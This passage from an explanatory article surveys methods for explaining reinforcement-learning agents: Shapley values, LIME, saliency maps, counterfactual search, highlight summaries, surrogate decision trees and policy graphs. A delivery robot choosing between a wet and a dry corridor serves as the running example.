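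More access doesn't always help. Pando, a 2026 study cited by Rachum and colleagues, compared ways of auditing AI models for alignment problems. Most methods that used a model's internals did no better than prompting the model on the same budget. This is only indirect evidence for the robot, whose policy can't answer questions in words. STACHE is a more relevant example. It tests the agent itself instead of a surrogate, so its results about the agent's choices are exact. A method with little access can be used to answer fewer questions, but the answers can still be accurate.

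The results can also be hard to read, as with the influence figures for Mountain Car. Elashkin and Grumberg acknowledge that their counterfactuals may be less interpretable when the variables are raw pixels. A person has to supply terms like "wet floor", which are specific to a particular environment. Policy graphs need only recordings as data, but a person has to write their predicates for each new task. Explanations for lay people will probably always depend on the environment to some extent.

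Krajna and colleagues go further and say that each type of data and learning model demands its own custom-made explanation tools. Their main point is that reinforcement learning needs different explanations from classification. This is a reason to be wary of borrowing LIME and SHAP, but it doesn't show that every robot needs its own method. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar criticism of taxonomies taken from general explainable AI, which they say ignore the reward and the policy.

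A purpose-built method need not make the agent perform worse, although Puiutta and Veith describe such a trade-off. Heuillet and colleagues found that agents with readable designs could usually match the state of the art on their own tasks, and that building in knowledge of the task generally improved performance. Vouros also warns against assuming a trade-off when deciding whether to add explanations to a finished agent or design the agent to be explainable. He thinks the right choice may depend on the field and on how people will use the agent.

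### Choosing a method for the robot

Suppose the company bought its robot from a supplier who keeps the weights secret but lets customers query the policy. The company should start with the resident's question, why the robot took the long corridor, and work out what information would answer it. It may only need to query the policy twice, once with the floor wet and once with it dry, keeping everything else the same. If the robot switches to the short corridor when the floor is dry, the company has its answer without needing the weights. If the robot still takes the long one, the wet floor alone doesn't explain the choice, and the company can vary something else.

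The choice also depends on what will change. If the supplier updates the robot every few months, the company should avoid any method that depends on the network's internals. The building will change much less, so someone can write a list of predicates for its corridors, doors and lifts once and use it for years. A general method with a hand-written vocabulary therefore suits this company better than a purely general method or one built around the network. If the robot sees only camera images, someone also has to produce a convincing picture of the same corridor with a dry floor.

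Queries may not answer a question about the robot's purpose, such as whether it is protecting itself or the cleaner's work. The company could ask the supplier what the reward function penalises, and test the answer with further queries. If residents often ask such questions, the company could pay the supplier to split the reward into named parts when it next trains the robot.

Before spending much, the company should compare the method with something simpler. Rachum and colleagues intend to judge each explanation method against the best alternative that has the same access but uses no explanation method. For the resident, that alternative might be a notice of the delay. If the notice serves her just as well, the company doesn't need to pay for an explanation method.

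The supplier's engineer, by contrast, controls the training, and he wants to know whether the penalty for slipping is too high. The reward function already has separate terms, so he can have the agent learn a Q-value for each. This means retraining the robot, but he has to do that for the next update anyway.

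## Explaining a single decision by testing the agent from outside

A company that can only query its robot can still learn which sensor readings mattered to a decision by altering what the robot senses and recording how its action changes. LIME, Shapley values and saliency maps use such tests to score each part of the input. Counterfactual methods use them to find a similar situation in which the agent would have acted differently.

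Suppose the robot's policy doesn't always take the same action in the same state but chooses with certain probabilities. At the fork it registered a wet floor and a low battery, and its probability of taking the long corridor was 0.90. An engineer hides one or both readings from the policy and notes the probability each time:

| What the policy knows | Probability of the long corridor |
|---|---|
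| Neither reading | 0.30 |
| Wet floor only | 0.70 |
| Low battery only | 0.30 |
| Both readings | 0.90 |

### Fitting a simple formula with LIME

LIME explains a decision with a simple formula that only has to match the agent in situations close to that decision. It was first developed for classifiers. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) describes how it works on an agent that sees pictures. LIME divides the picture into patches, called superpixels. It makes many copies with different combinations of patches blacked out and records the agent's output for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to these outputs, giving more importance to copies close to the original. Each patch's weight in the sum is its score.

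The robot has two readings instead of patches, so four versions of the input cover every combination. Suppose the engineer counts the original nine times, the versions with one hidden reading three times each, and the version with both hidden once. The best fit is then:

probability of the long corridor ≈ 0.19 + 0.55 (if the policy knows the floor is wet) + 0.15 (if it knows the battery is low)

The formula gives 0.89 for the real situation, where the true figure is 0.90, but only 0.19 with both readings hidden, where the true figure is 0.30. LIME's formula is meant to match well near the decision, even if it matches poorly far from it. But someone has to decide how fast the weights fall off. If all four versions counted equally, the scores would be 0.50 and 0.10, and nothing about the robot determines which pair is right. With pictures, the engineer must also choose how to cut out the patches,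 and Huber and colleagues found that LIME depends heavily on that choice.

### Sharing out the credit with Shapley values

Shapley values replace the free choice of weights with a rule. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group of players achieves together. Each player's share depends on how much it adds to the groups it could join. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* illustrates the idea with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third party has two. Any two parties can pass a law and none can do it alone, so each gets a third of the credit.

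For the robot, the players are the two readings, and they have to share the rise from 0.30 to 0.90. The engineer reveals them to the policy one after the other, in both possible orders:

- With the floor first, the probability rises by 0.40 to 0.70, and the battery then adds 0.20.
- With the battery first, the probability stays at 0.30, and the floor then adds 0.60.

The floor's share is the average of 0.40 and 0.60, which is 0.5. The battery's share is the average of 0.20 and 0, which is 0.1. Together they make 0.6, exactly the rise that needed explaining. For n readings, the share of reading i is

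φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

Here C is each possible group of the other readings in turn, |C| is the number of readings in the group, and v(C) is the probability when the policy is given only those readings. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the readings in C come before i.

Shapley values are the only shares that satisfy four conditions. The shares must add up to the whole change. Readings that always add the same amount must get equal shares, and a reading that never adds anything must get none. If an agent mixes two policies in some proportion, the shares must mix in the same proportion. SHAP, a widely used software package, applies Shapley values to machine-learning models. One of its techniques computes them with a weighted fit much like LIME's, using weights derived from these conditions.

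The resident could now hear that the robot took the long corridor mainly because the floor was wet and partly because its battery was low. That is a fair account of what influenced the robot, but it doesn't tell her what the robot is trying to achieve, since more than one goal would fit the same shares. The battery's share of 0.1 also doesn't show that a low battery made no difference unless the policy knew about the floor. The shares explain only how far the robot departed from its average behaviour. If it took the long corridor in every state, both shares would be zero.

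### Explaining the right quantity

SVERL, a framework by Beechey, Smith and Şimşek that adapts Shapley values to reinforcement learning, uses separate calculations for an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour and predictions of those outcomes. The results can differ greatly. In one example, an agent playing noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent must block a winning line. The outcome calculation gives the most credit to the opponent's two marks, because the agent might not block if it couldn't see them. The prediction calculation gives every square zero, because neither player makes mistakes, so every game ends in a draw and no square helps to predict the result.

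*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* criticises several earlier studies for applying SHAP to an agent's estimate of its return. Doing so explains the estimate but cannot reliably explain why the agent acted as it did.

Even the outcome calculation covers only a single step, because it hides readings in the state being examined and lets the agent see everything in other states. For the robot, it would show what the wet-floor reading is worth at this fork, but not what the sensor is worth over a whole delivery. Averaging the explanations of behaviour over all the states the agent visits doesn't show this either. For any given action, each reading's average share is exactly zero, because the shares measure departures from average behaviour, which cancel out.

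### What to put in place of a hidden reading

A policy normally needs a complete input, so the engineer cannot leave a reading out. SHAP typically fills the gap with values from other situations, whether or not they fit the remaining readings. This can produce impossible combinations, such as a robot that is both plugged into its charging station and halfway down a corridor. The policy still outputs an action, but it was never trained to choose well on such inputs, so the action is weak evidence of how it makes real decisions.

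SVERL avoids this by averaging over states the agent visits. To find the probability when only the wet floor is known, it averages the policy's behavior over all the wet-floor states in the agent's experience, giving common states more weight. However, a reading can then get credit just for occurring alongside another. For example, the vehicle that follows road signs obeys only the arrows, and it meets a right arrow with ten miles and then a left arrow with two. Because the distance alone would also reveal which way it will turn, SVERL gives the arrow and the distance 0.25 each.

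Filling the gap from other situations would give the arrow 0.5 and the distance nothing, which better explains a vehicle that ignores distances. However, it requires asking how the vehicle would respond to a sign it never encounters, with a left arrow and ten miles. The framework's defence is that neural networks rarely ignore an input completely. This is reasonable for developers, who may want to know which readings carry the same information, but more troubling for lay people. If the cleaner's trolley always stands beside the wet floor, the resident might be told that the robot was avoiding the trolley. The engineer could check this by putting the trolley on a dry floor.

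Shapley values are also easy to over-interpret. In an earlier paper, the SVERL researchers accidentally swapped the contributions of a taxi's two coordinates and discussed the swapped figures as if they were right. They later corrected the mistake. If a method's inventors can explain wrong numbers without noticing, a resident is unlikely to notice an error either.

### The cost of checking every combination

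Two readings have four combinations, 16 have 65,536, and 36 have nearly 69 billion. An exact calculation also has to average over the agent's states for each combination. The SVERL framework's version of Minesweeper, with 16 squares and about 175,000 states, is close to the limit for exact calculation. A delivery robot's sensors produce far more than 16 numbers. LIME and SHAP also have to start afresh for each decision, so Saulières considers that a linear model tree takes less computation. This tree is a surrogate for the whole policy, with a simple formula at the end of each branch. Once someone has trained it, the formulas already give the influence of each reading.

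*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) presents FastSVERL, which also does the work in advance, by training two neural networks. The first is given states with random readings hidden and learns to estimate what the policy would do on average. The second learns to output a share for each reading. During training, it is penalized whenever the shares of a random group of readings don't add up to the effect of revealing that group. Once trained, it can explain any state almost immediately.

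Beechey and Şimşek compared the results with exact values in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight features and 53 states. The average squared error fell below 0.01. This test measured shares of the return, but on the robot's probability scale a squared error of 0.01 would mean a typical mistake of 0.1, as large as the battery's entire share. They then moved to versions with 24, 30 and 36 features, the largest with at least 280 billion states. Training needed about the same number of updates each time, so the method scales. Nobody can calculate the exact values for these larger versions, so it is unknown whether the method remains accurate. A low error in the second network shows only that it agrees with the first, which may be wrong.

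In one position from the largest game, the method gave most of the credit to the recent guesses that narrowed down the code and none to the empty rows. That looks sensible, though the taxi's swapped coordinates are a reason not to rely on such impressions. Beechey and Şimşek consider user studies an essential next step.

### Marking the parts of a picture that matter

For an agent that sees images, the scores can be drawn over the image as a saliency map. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a well-known way to do this. The method blurs a small circle of the screen, which gives the agent less information about what is there, and measures how much the agent's outputs change. The score is proportional to the square of that change. The software repeats this at every fifth pixel, enlarges the resulting grid of scores to the size of the screen and overlays it on the game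 in colour. It can make separate maps for the agent's choice of action and its estimate of how good the situation is.

Other techniques disturb the picture differently. Occlusion slides a black square across it. RISE covers it with thousands of random masks and gives a pixel a high score if the agent's Q-value tends to be high when that pixel is visible. SARFA instead differs mainly in how it scores the changes, counting only effects specific to the chosen action.

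A saliency map that highlights the puddle in the robot's camera image is not enough to show that the robot recognised the puddle and steered around it. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims from 11 papers that researchers had based on saliency maps. Of these, 40 used the map to explain the agent's behaviour, but the researchers had backed up only three of those with further evidence. Some claims were impossible to refute, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

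Atrey and colleagues then tested three such stories, using versions of Atari games that let an experimenter move objects. The first was about Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The agent's map highlighted the area around a gap in the wall, which fits the popular belief that such agents learn to aim the ball through a tunnel. But when the researchers shifted the gap sideways, the highlighting didn't reliably move with it, even when they shifted the ball and paddle too. What the agent had learned therefore depended on where the gap was.

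The second story came from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score glowed almost as strongly as the player's figure. This suggested that the agent used the score to find its way. The researchers froze the score, counted it down or replaced it with random numbers. The agent collected less reward, often because it died early, so the score did affect its play. But the glow hardly changed, and the small changes were at best weakly correlated with the loss of reward. Anyone relying on the map would have missed the difference between an agent playing well and one failing. In the third test, enemies seemed to glow more when they came close. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relation between glow and distance, and moving the enemies had almost no effect.

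These tests cover only two games and agents trained with one algorithm, and they are clearer evidence against the stories told about the saliency maps than against the maps themselves. The Breakout map may have been accurate about the frame it showed, and the mistake may have been to infer from "this area matters" that "the agent aims at tunnels". Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses, which then have to be tested by changing the situation, as moving the puddle would do for the robot.

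### Do the maps match the agent at all?

Huber, Limmer and André addressed this more basic doubt by benchmarking LIME, occlusion, RISE, SARFA and the blurring technique. They used agents trained on four Atari games and 1,000 states from each.

Their first test replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that depends on what the agent has learned should then change completely. Most did, but the blurring technique's maps changed little when they randomised the output layer, which has the most direct influence on the action. They traced the fault to the scoring, which added up the changes for all actions. When they counted only the chosen action, the maps depended much more on that layer. This is a useful reply to the critics because it shows that at least one failure came from the scoring formula rather than the whole approach.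 LIME failed on one of the three similarity measures, though probably because its patches have the same outlines whatever the agent has learned.

For the second test, the researchers hid the whole picture and uncovered it a little at a time, starting with the pixels the map ranked highest. If the ranking is right, the agent's output for its original action should recover quickly. SARFA was best at finding what made the chosen action better than the others, and occlusion was best at finding what made the situation good or bad. For example, every technique except SARFA regularly highlighted the game's score, which is a good sign of how well the game is going.

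The results also depended on how the test hid parts of the picture. Maps made with black squares did well when the test used black and badly when it used random noise. In the noise test, random maps were better than all the techniques at showing what favoured the chosen action in two of the four games. Making the occlusion maps with grey squares and the SARFA maps with noise improved those results, but both techniques then did only about as well as random maps when the test used black. The researchers had already tried 4,918 combinations of settings to give each technique a fair chance.

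Blacking out part of a picture has the same problem as hiding readings. Covering a wet floor with a black square doesn't make it look dry, so the map shows how the robot reacts to black squares. An engineer studying how the robot reacts to wet floors should change the picture in a way that could really happen.

### Searching for the smallest change that alters the action

Counterfactual methods present the changed situation itself, such as a dry floor, which the resident can understand without knowing anything about scores.

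STACHE, by Elashkin and Grumberg, finds such changes by an exact search. It treats two states as neighbours if they differ by one unit of change. The search starts from the real state and checks which action the policy takes in each neighbouring state. If the action is the same, the state joins the robustness region, and the search goes on to that state's neighbours. If the action is different, the search records the state as a counterfactual and doesn't continue beyond it. When there are no states left to check, the nearest counterfactuals show the smallest changes that alter the action. The search can't miss a nearer one, because every state closer than the nearest counterfactual is in the region, and the search checks all the neighbours of states in the region.

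In the taxi game, the trained agent's region for picking up the passenger consisted of three states that differed only in the destination, which does not affect whether she can get in. Moving either the taxi or the passenger by one step made the agent drive instead. A person can easily see from this that the agent ignores the destination when deciding to pick her up and responds to where she and the taxi are. The untrained agent drove into a wall, and its region consisted of nine states with no apparent logic.

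The method also exposed a weakness in an agent that walks to a goal on a small grid. For one position, the agent chose to move forward throughout a region of 16 states. For another, the region contained only two states, and shifting the agent by one square made it turn instead. A change of action isn't always a mistake, but this one seemed to have no good reason, and the agent's average reward would not have revealed the weakness.

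Searching a larger region takes longer, so Elashkin and Grumberg provide a shorter version of the search that stops once it has found all the nearest counterfactuals. The search may also find situations the agent can't reach. For example, the explanation "It would have gone the short way if it had been standing three metres to the left" may be correct even if there is a wall three metres to the left.

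### Generating a picture of the alternative

An exact search does not work when the state is a camera image, because almost every change to individual pixels produces nonsense. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) uses a neural network to generate the alternative image, and compares this to software that turns photographs of horses into zebras while leaving the background alone. In its Pac-Man example, the agent avoids the shortest route to a pill. The generated image has no ghost on that route, which suggests that the agent was avoiding the ghost and had not overlooked the route.

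The method trains two networks against each other. A generator alters the picture, and a discriminator learns to distinguish altered pictures from real ones and to predict which action the agent would take. The generator is trained to make pictures that the discriminator classifies as real and for which it predicts the desired action. The generator must also be able to change the picture back into the original, which discourages unnecessary alterations. The agent only supplies the recordings used in training, so the generator learns from the discriminator's predictions rather than from the agent's responses to the altered pictures.

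This probably explains why many of the pictures are wrong. When the researchers showed them to five agents, the pictures produced the intended action in 46% to 70% of cases, compared with 17% to 28% for an earlier method that needs access to the network's internals. The test was also artificial, because the agents normally see four successive frames, which show how things are moving, but the generator draws only one. The researchers copied it four times, so the agents saw a game in which nothing moved.

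In a test of the pictures on people, participants saw three Pac-Man agents, which had learned from different rewards to chase blue ghosts, eat power pills or stay alive, and had to name the object that mattered most to each. The average score out of three was 0.80 for the 30 people who saw no counterfactuals, 1.18 for the 28 who saw the earlier method's pictures, and 1.65 for the 23 who saw GANterfactual-RL's. That is a substantial gain, although the last group still got nearly half the answers wrong. The gain is also somewhat uncertain. Each group began with about 30 people, and people could be excluded for never looking at the counterfactuals, which could not apply to the group that had none. The remaining 23 may therefore have been more conscientious than the people they were compared with.

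Participants then chose which agent should play for them, either to score points or to survive. The counterfactuals made no significant difference. Huber and colleagues suggest that this task also required knowledge of the game, because the agent that survives longest doesn't necessarily score the most points. People who saw GANterfactual-RL's pictures were no more satisfied than those who saw none, and some complained about visual flaws. If the success rates for these agents, 46% to 59%, also held for the pictures in the study, about half of those pictures were also misleading, so it is surprising that they helped at all. Perhaps a picture that repeatedly alters the ghosts shows people that ghosts matter, even when it is wrong about the agent's next move.

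### Finding alternatives the agent could reach

Gajcin (2025) argues in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that similarity in appearance is a poor guide when situations develop over time, because two states can differ in one detail and still be many steps apart. RACCER therefore tries out actions in a simulator to find states that the agent could reach soon and without relying much on chance.

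One version of RACCER builds a tree of possible futures. It starts from the present state, picks a promising branch, tries every action at its end and scores the resulting states. It then passes the scores back along the branch so that the next round focuses on better options. Because an action can have different results, each result gets its own branch. Two other versions use evolutionary algorithms, which keep and vary the best action sequences found so far. Gajcin also distinguishes counterfactuals that lie in the future from those that would have required a different past. For the robot, the first kind might be "if it waits until the floor dries, it will take the short corridor", and the second "if it had set out before the cleaner started, it would have taken the short corridor". The resident can act on the first by accepting a short wait and on the second by ordering earlier next time.

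In a user study with a small grid world, RACCER's counterfactuals helped people understand the agent better than GANterfactual-RL's did. The comparison supports Gajcin's view that reachability matters, but it doesn't show how much people would have understood without any counterfactual. The search also takes a lot of computation when there are many actions to try. With ten possible actions, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps, and this made the search difficult for RACCER on a simulated bike-sharing system.

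Gajcin's other method, SGRL, produces *semifactuals*, which describe a very different situation in which the result would have been the same, such as "Even if the battery had been full, the robot would have taken the long corridor." In her farming example, more rain would not have made the fruit heavier. STACHE's robustness region contains the same kind of information, since the agent takes the same action in every state in it.

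People rated SGRL's explanations highly, but the study found no significant effect on how they saw or understood the agent compared with a simpler way of choosing semifactuals. Because both groups received semifactuals, the result counts against SGRL's refinements more than against semifactuals in general. Semifactuals are still probably less useful than counterfactuals, because each one rules out only one explanation. They help mainly when someone already suspects the wrong cause. A resident who thinks the robot was saving its battery would learn from a semifactual that this wasn't the reason, but a resident with no theory would learn more from being told about the floor.

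## Explaining overall behaviour from recordings

A resident who meets the robot every day may care more about what it usually does than about any one trip. Each test described so far examines one state at a time, so showing her the robot's usual behaviour would require testing a great many states. The alternative is to record the robot at work and condense the recordings into a summary she can understand. Researchers have turned such recordings into short videos, decision trees, rules and graphs.

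### Choosing clips by what is at stake

Most of the robot's day consists of rolling along empty corridors, which nobody would want to watch. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select the moments at which the choice of action matters most. They define the importance of a state as the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The algorithm runs the agent in a simulator and calculates this number at every step. A state that scores higher than the least important state in the summary replaces it. Each clip also includes the steps before and after the important state. In Amir and Amir's Pac-Man experiments, a summary consisted of five 40-step clips chosen from 50 games.

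Suppose the robot's Q-values at the wet fork are 6.5 for the long corridor and 5.0 for the short one, a gap of 1.5. At the top of a staircase, they are 6.0 for turning away and −20 for driving on, a gap of 26. Because the gap is larger at the stairs, the summary will show the robot turning away from them. A safety inspector would want to see that, but the resident asked about the fork. The measure has the same tendency in Pac-Man, where *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the important states were those right beside food or close to a ghost.

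A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV makes the fork more likely to appear in the summary. It compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, so a second staircase competes for a place with the first staircase, not with the fork. *I Don't Think So* (2021) describes another variant, which measures a state's importance by the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions. It therefore selects states where the best action is clearly better than every other, whereas the original measure selects states where a blunder would do a lot of harm. If the robot could also wait at the top of the stairs, with a Q-value of 5.8, the gap there would shrink to 0.2 and the fork would become the more important state.

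All three versions need Q-values, so a company cannot use them if its supplier keeps the Q-values secret. The Q-values are also the agent's own estimates. A robot that has never learned that stairs are dangerous would give all its actions on stairs similar values, and the summary would leave out the stairs, where the robot is most likely to have an accident. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may not recognise the states that people consider important.

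Two experiments tested HIGHLIGHTS summaries on three Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. People saw clips of two agents at a time and chose which one should play for them, with a small bonus for picking the better one. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of a game. The opening clips were especially misleading in what should have been the easiest comparison, apparently because the best agent took more risks early in the game. In the second experiment, with 48 people, the odds were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with HIGHLIGHTS in the hardest comparison, but HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did not improve them in the others.

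This is good evidence that clips help people tell a strong agent from a weak one. But the resident has only one robot and wants to predict what it will do. The summary also doesn't show how often each situation occurs, so someone who has watched five clips of staircases may think the robot spends much of its day beside stairs. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which builds similar videos, adds that viewers sometimes cannot tell which part of the behaviour a clip is meant to highlight.

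Researchers have tried adding saliency maps to such clips or replacing the clips with text. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) found that about three-quarters of 192 participants preferred a written summary to HIGHLIGHTS clips, although the summary made no significant difference to how well they identified agents.

### Letting people request clips

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets the user choose which clips to see. The system records the agent in a simulator and labels every frame with predicates such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car". The user then selects from drop-down menus how a clip should start, how it should end, and what should change or stay the same in between. The system translates these choices into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and searches the recordings for matching clips. The system needs no Q-values,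 but someone who knows the task has to write the predicates. Amitai and colleagues first let people type requests freely, but many requests, such as "The Frog can jump longer", were too vague to search for.

Their first study tested whether lay people could use the menus. Forty people had about ten minutes of training on a simulated motorway, then answered six multiple-choice questions by matching requests to clips or descriptions. They beat chance on all six and got about 90% right on four. About 90% of the mistakes came from mixing up "behind" and "in front of" or ignoring the condition on what happens in the middle of a clip. Lay people can evidently learn to make requests, but the study didn't measure whether the clips taught them anything about the agent.

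The second study compared ASQ-IT with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos, using 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI. A simulated car drove normally until it was in the second lane and above another car on the screen, and from then on it tried to crash. The students watched two videos of this, proposed possible triggers, and then checked their ideas with one of the two methods. The average score of the eight ASQ-IT users rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3, while that of the five HIGHLIGHTS-DIV users fell from 2.0 to 1.4. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV users complained that their videos tended to show moments close to crashes without necessarily including the trigger, which is consistent with selecting moments by how dangerous they are. But the groups were very small and started from very different scores, so some of the change may be due to chance.

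Requested clips can also mislead, because the system returns only clips that satisfy the request and so leaves out failed attempts. An experimenter had to explain this to one student, who tried to challenge the car by requesting clips that ended in a particular lane. Similarly, if the resident requests clips that start at the wet fork and end at her door, she will never see the robot fall. To see falls, she would have to request clips without specifying where they end. *TREX* avoids requests by grouping similar stretches of recorded behaviour automatically, but someone then has to work out what the members of each group have in common.

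### Training a readable copy of the agent

Viewers of clips have to find the pattern in the agent's behaviour themselves. A surrogate model makes that pattern explicit, for example as a decision tree that predicts the robot's action from its sensor readings. The obvious way to make such a tree is to train it on recordings of the agent's choices.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* why this can go wrong when the tree acts on its own. After one mistake, the tree may take the robot into a state that the recordings don't cover, where further mistakes are more likely. If the tree errs with probability ε in the agent's usual states, the expected number of mistakes over T steps can be as high as T²ε, compared with Tε if mistakes didn't compound. For a 100-step trip and an error rate of one in a thousand,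 that means up to 10 expected mistakes instead of 0.1.

Their algorithm, DAgger, collects the missing data:

1. Record the agent and train a first tree on its choices.
2. Let the tree control the robot and record the states it reaches.
3. Find out what the agent would have done in each of those states.
4. Add these answers to the data and train a new tree on everything collected so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, and keep the tree that does best in a final check.

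Recordings alone are therefore not enough for DAgger, which also requires querying the agent and running the tree in the environment or a simulator.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) found in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* that DAgger produced much larger trees than necessary because it treats all mistakes alike. Their version, VIPER, picks each training example with probability proportional to the gap between the value of following the agent's policy and the Q-value of the worst action. For an agent that always takes the best action, this is the gap HIGHLIGHTS uses. An example from the top of the stairs is therefore about 17 times as likely to be picked as one from the fork. If the agent has no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithms of its action probabilities instead.

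VIPER's trees were about a tenth of the size of DAgger's. They had fewer than 1,000 nodes and performed perfectly in the video game Pong and two simpler tasks, although the Pong tree received a short list of quantities instead of the screen's pixels. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that these trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. Some agents may be impossible to copy well with a small tree, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree performs poorly when it cannot approximate the agent well.

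Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees mainly because computers can check them. In a simplified version of Pong, their software found a situation in which the tree would lose and showed that a slightly longer paddle would fix the problem, without anyone having to read the tree.

### What a fidelity score can hide

*Fidelity* is how closely a surrogate matches the agent, measured most simply as the share of decisions on which the two agree. Suppose a small tree agrees with the robot on 95 of 100 recorded decisions at doors, lifts, staircases and forks. The other five are the only ones in which the short corridor was wet, and each time the robot took the long corridor but the tree predicted the short one. Anyone reading the tree would conclude that the robot always takes the shortest route. The tree has 95% fidelity but is wrong about every decision of the kind the resident asked about.

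Weighting decisions by how much was at stake, as VIPER does in training, raises this tree's fidelity slightly. If two of the 95 correct predictions were for the top of the stairs, with a gap of 26, and every other decision had a gap of 1.5, the weighted fidelity would be 96%. This weighting suits someone who wants a safe copy of the robot, but it gives the resident's question even less weight.

A low agreement score can be just as misleading about performance. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which one policy disagrees with the agent on only a small share of its decisions and earns nothing, while another disagrees on a large share and earns almost the full reward. However, reward alone is not enough to judge an explanation. A tree might deliver parcels as well as the robot does by taking different corridors, in which case it would be a good policy but would describe the robot's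 behaviour wrongly.

The company could guard against both errors by reporting fidelity separately for each kind of situation. The tree above would score 95 out of 95 when the short corridor was dry and 0 out of 5 when it was wet.

### Rules and image-based surrogates

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) breaks the score down by action. Inductive logic programming searches for if-then rules that fit a set of examples. Here the examples are the agent's recorded choices, which the researchers describe with predicates they wrote. For the robot, the search might produce the rule "take the long corridor if the short one is wet and the detour is under a minute".

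Their *activation rate* measures how well the rules for a given action match what the agent does. If the robot took the long corridor only on those five wet trips, rules that missed them would have an activation rate of zero for that action. Other measures show how much each predicate contributes and how far two sets of rules differ in wording or in meaning. An engineer could use these to check whether an update changed the robot's behaviour even if its average reward stayed the same. Veronese and colleagues tried the measures on a road junction, a warehouse and a contest between agents. They found differences in how well the agents had learned individual actions, which the total reward did not show.

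They consider it an advantage that the measures don't depend on users, whose judgements vary between groups. This makes results easier to compare. But a rule can match the agent perfectly and still be too long for the resident to follow, and only a test with people would show this.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) makes surrogates for agents that see images. It records 1,000 games per environment, uses a neural network to compress each image into 16 numbers, and fits a decision tree and two kinds of weighted formula (linear and logistic regression) to the agent's choices. Decision trees generally did best, and linear regression did worst in most settings. Overall, the surrogates stayed competitive with the original agents. The method uses only states that the agent itself reached, the shortcut that Ross and colleagues warned about, so how well a surrogate plays on its own matters more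 than its fidelity.

One agent in the Pac-Man tests took the same action throughout its recordings, so its Shapley values were close to zero. A surrogate could match it perfectly by always predicting that action, so high fidelity for this agent would not be evidence that the method works well.

ReShap's trees are harder to read because their inputs are 16 unnamed numbers produced by a network. Qian and colleagues use a language model to describe the surrogates in words, but someone still has to work out what each number represents. They also designed a study with two tasks. In the first, participants use the surrogate to work out what the agent would do in a given state, which tests whether they can follow it. In the second, they watch clips of the agent and the surrogate and rate how much they trust each one, though those ratings may depend mostly on how well each one seems to play.

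### How large a tree a lay person can read

A tree with 999 nodes has 499 questions and 500 possible endings. If it is well balanced, each decision takes about nine questions, so a patient person could follow a single trip. To learn the whole policy, they would have to read 500 rules with about nine conditions each. A tree with three levels of questions has at most eight endings and is short enough to read in full, but it might miss the wet floor. Saulières describes the same trade-off for an agent that plays Mario. Deeper surrogate trees came closer to the agent's performance but were harder to interpret.

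The number of nodes can also be a poor guide to how easy a tree is to read. Some of the trees in his survey have questions about weighted sums, such as whether 0.4 times the speed minus 1.2 times the distance is above zero. Such questions keep a tree small, but most people would find several plain questions easier. He also describes another method that shows its trees as flowcharts with the questions in ordinary language, which would suit the resident much better.

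She doesn't need to see the whole tree. The company could train one large enough to match the robot's behaviour on wet floors, trace the robot's decision through it, and find the question that decides between the two corridors. If that question is about the floor, her answer is "the short corridor was wet". The size of the tree then matters less to her than how accurately it matches the robot's behaviour at that question.

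### Counting what the agent does

A *policy graph* predicts both the robot's action and what happens next, whereas a tree predicts only the action. Each node is a combination of predicates, such as "at the fork, short corridor wet", and each arrow stands for an action and the combination that followed it. The probability on an arrow is a proportion of the recorded cases. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Intention-aware policy graphs* that partial recordings are enough.

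Suppose the robot, which chooses with certain probabilities, has passed the fork 200 times:

| Short corridor | Visits | Took the long corridor | Took the short corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Dry | 150 | 25 | 125 |

The agent slipped on three of the 15 trips through the wet corridor, so the arrow from "at the fork, short corridor wet" to "slipped" has a probability of 15/50 × 3/15 = 0.06.

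Saulières describes a policy graph that answers three kinds of question. For the robot, the answers might be:

- *What will you do when the short corridor is wet?* Probably take the long one, as in 35 of 50 cases.
- *When do you take the long corridor?* Often when the short one is wet, but 25 of the 60 long trips happened when it was dry.
- *Why did you not take the short corridor?* Because it was wet. In the most similar situation, with a dry floor, the robot usually takes it.

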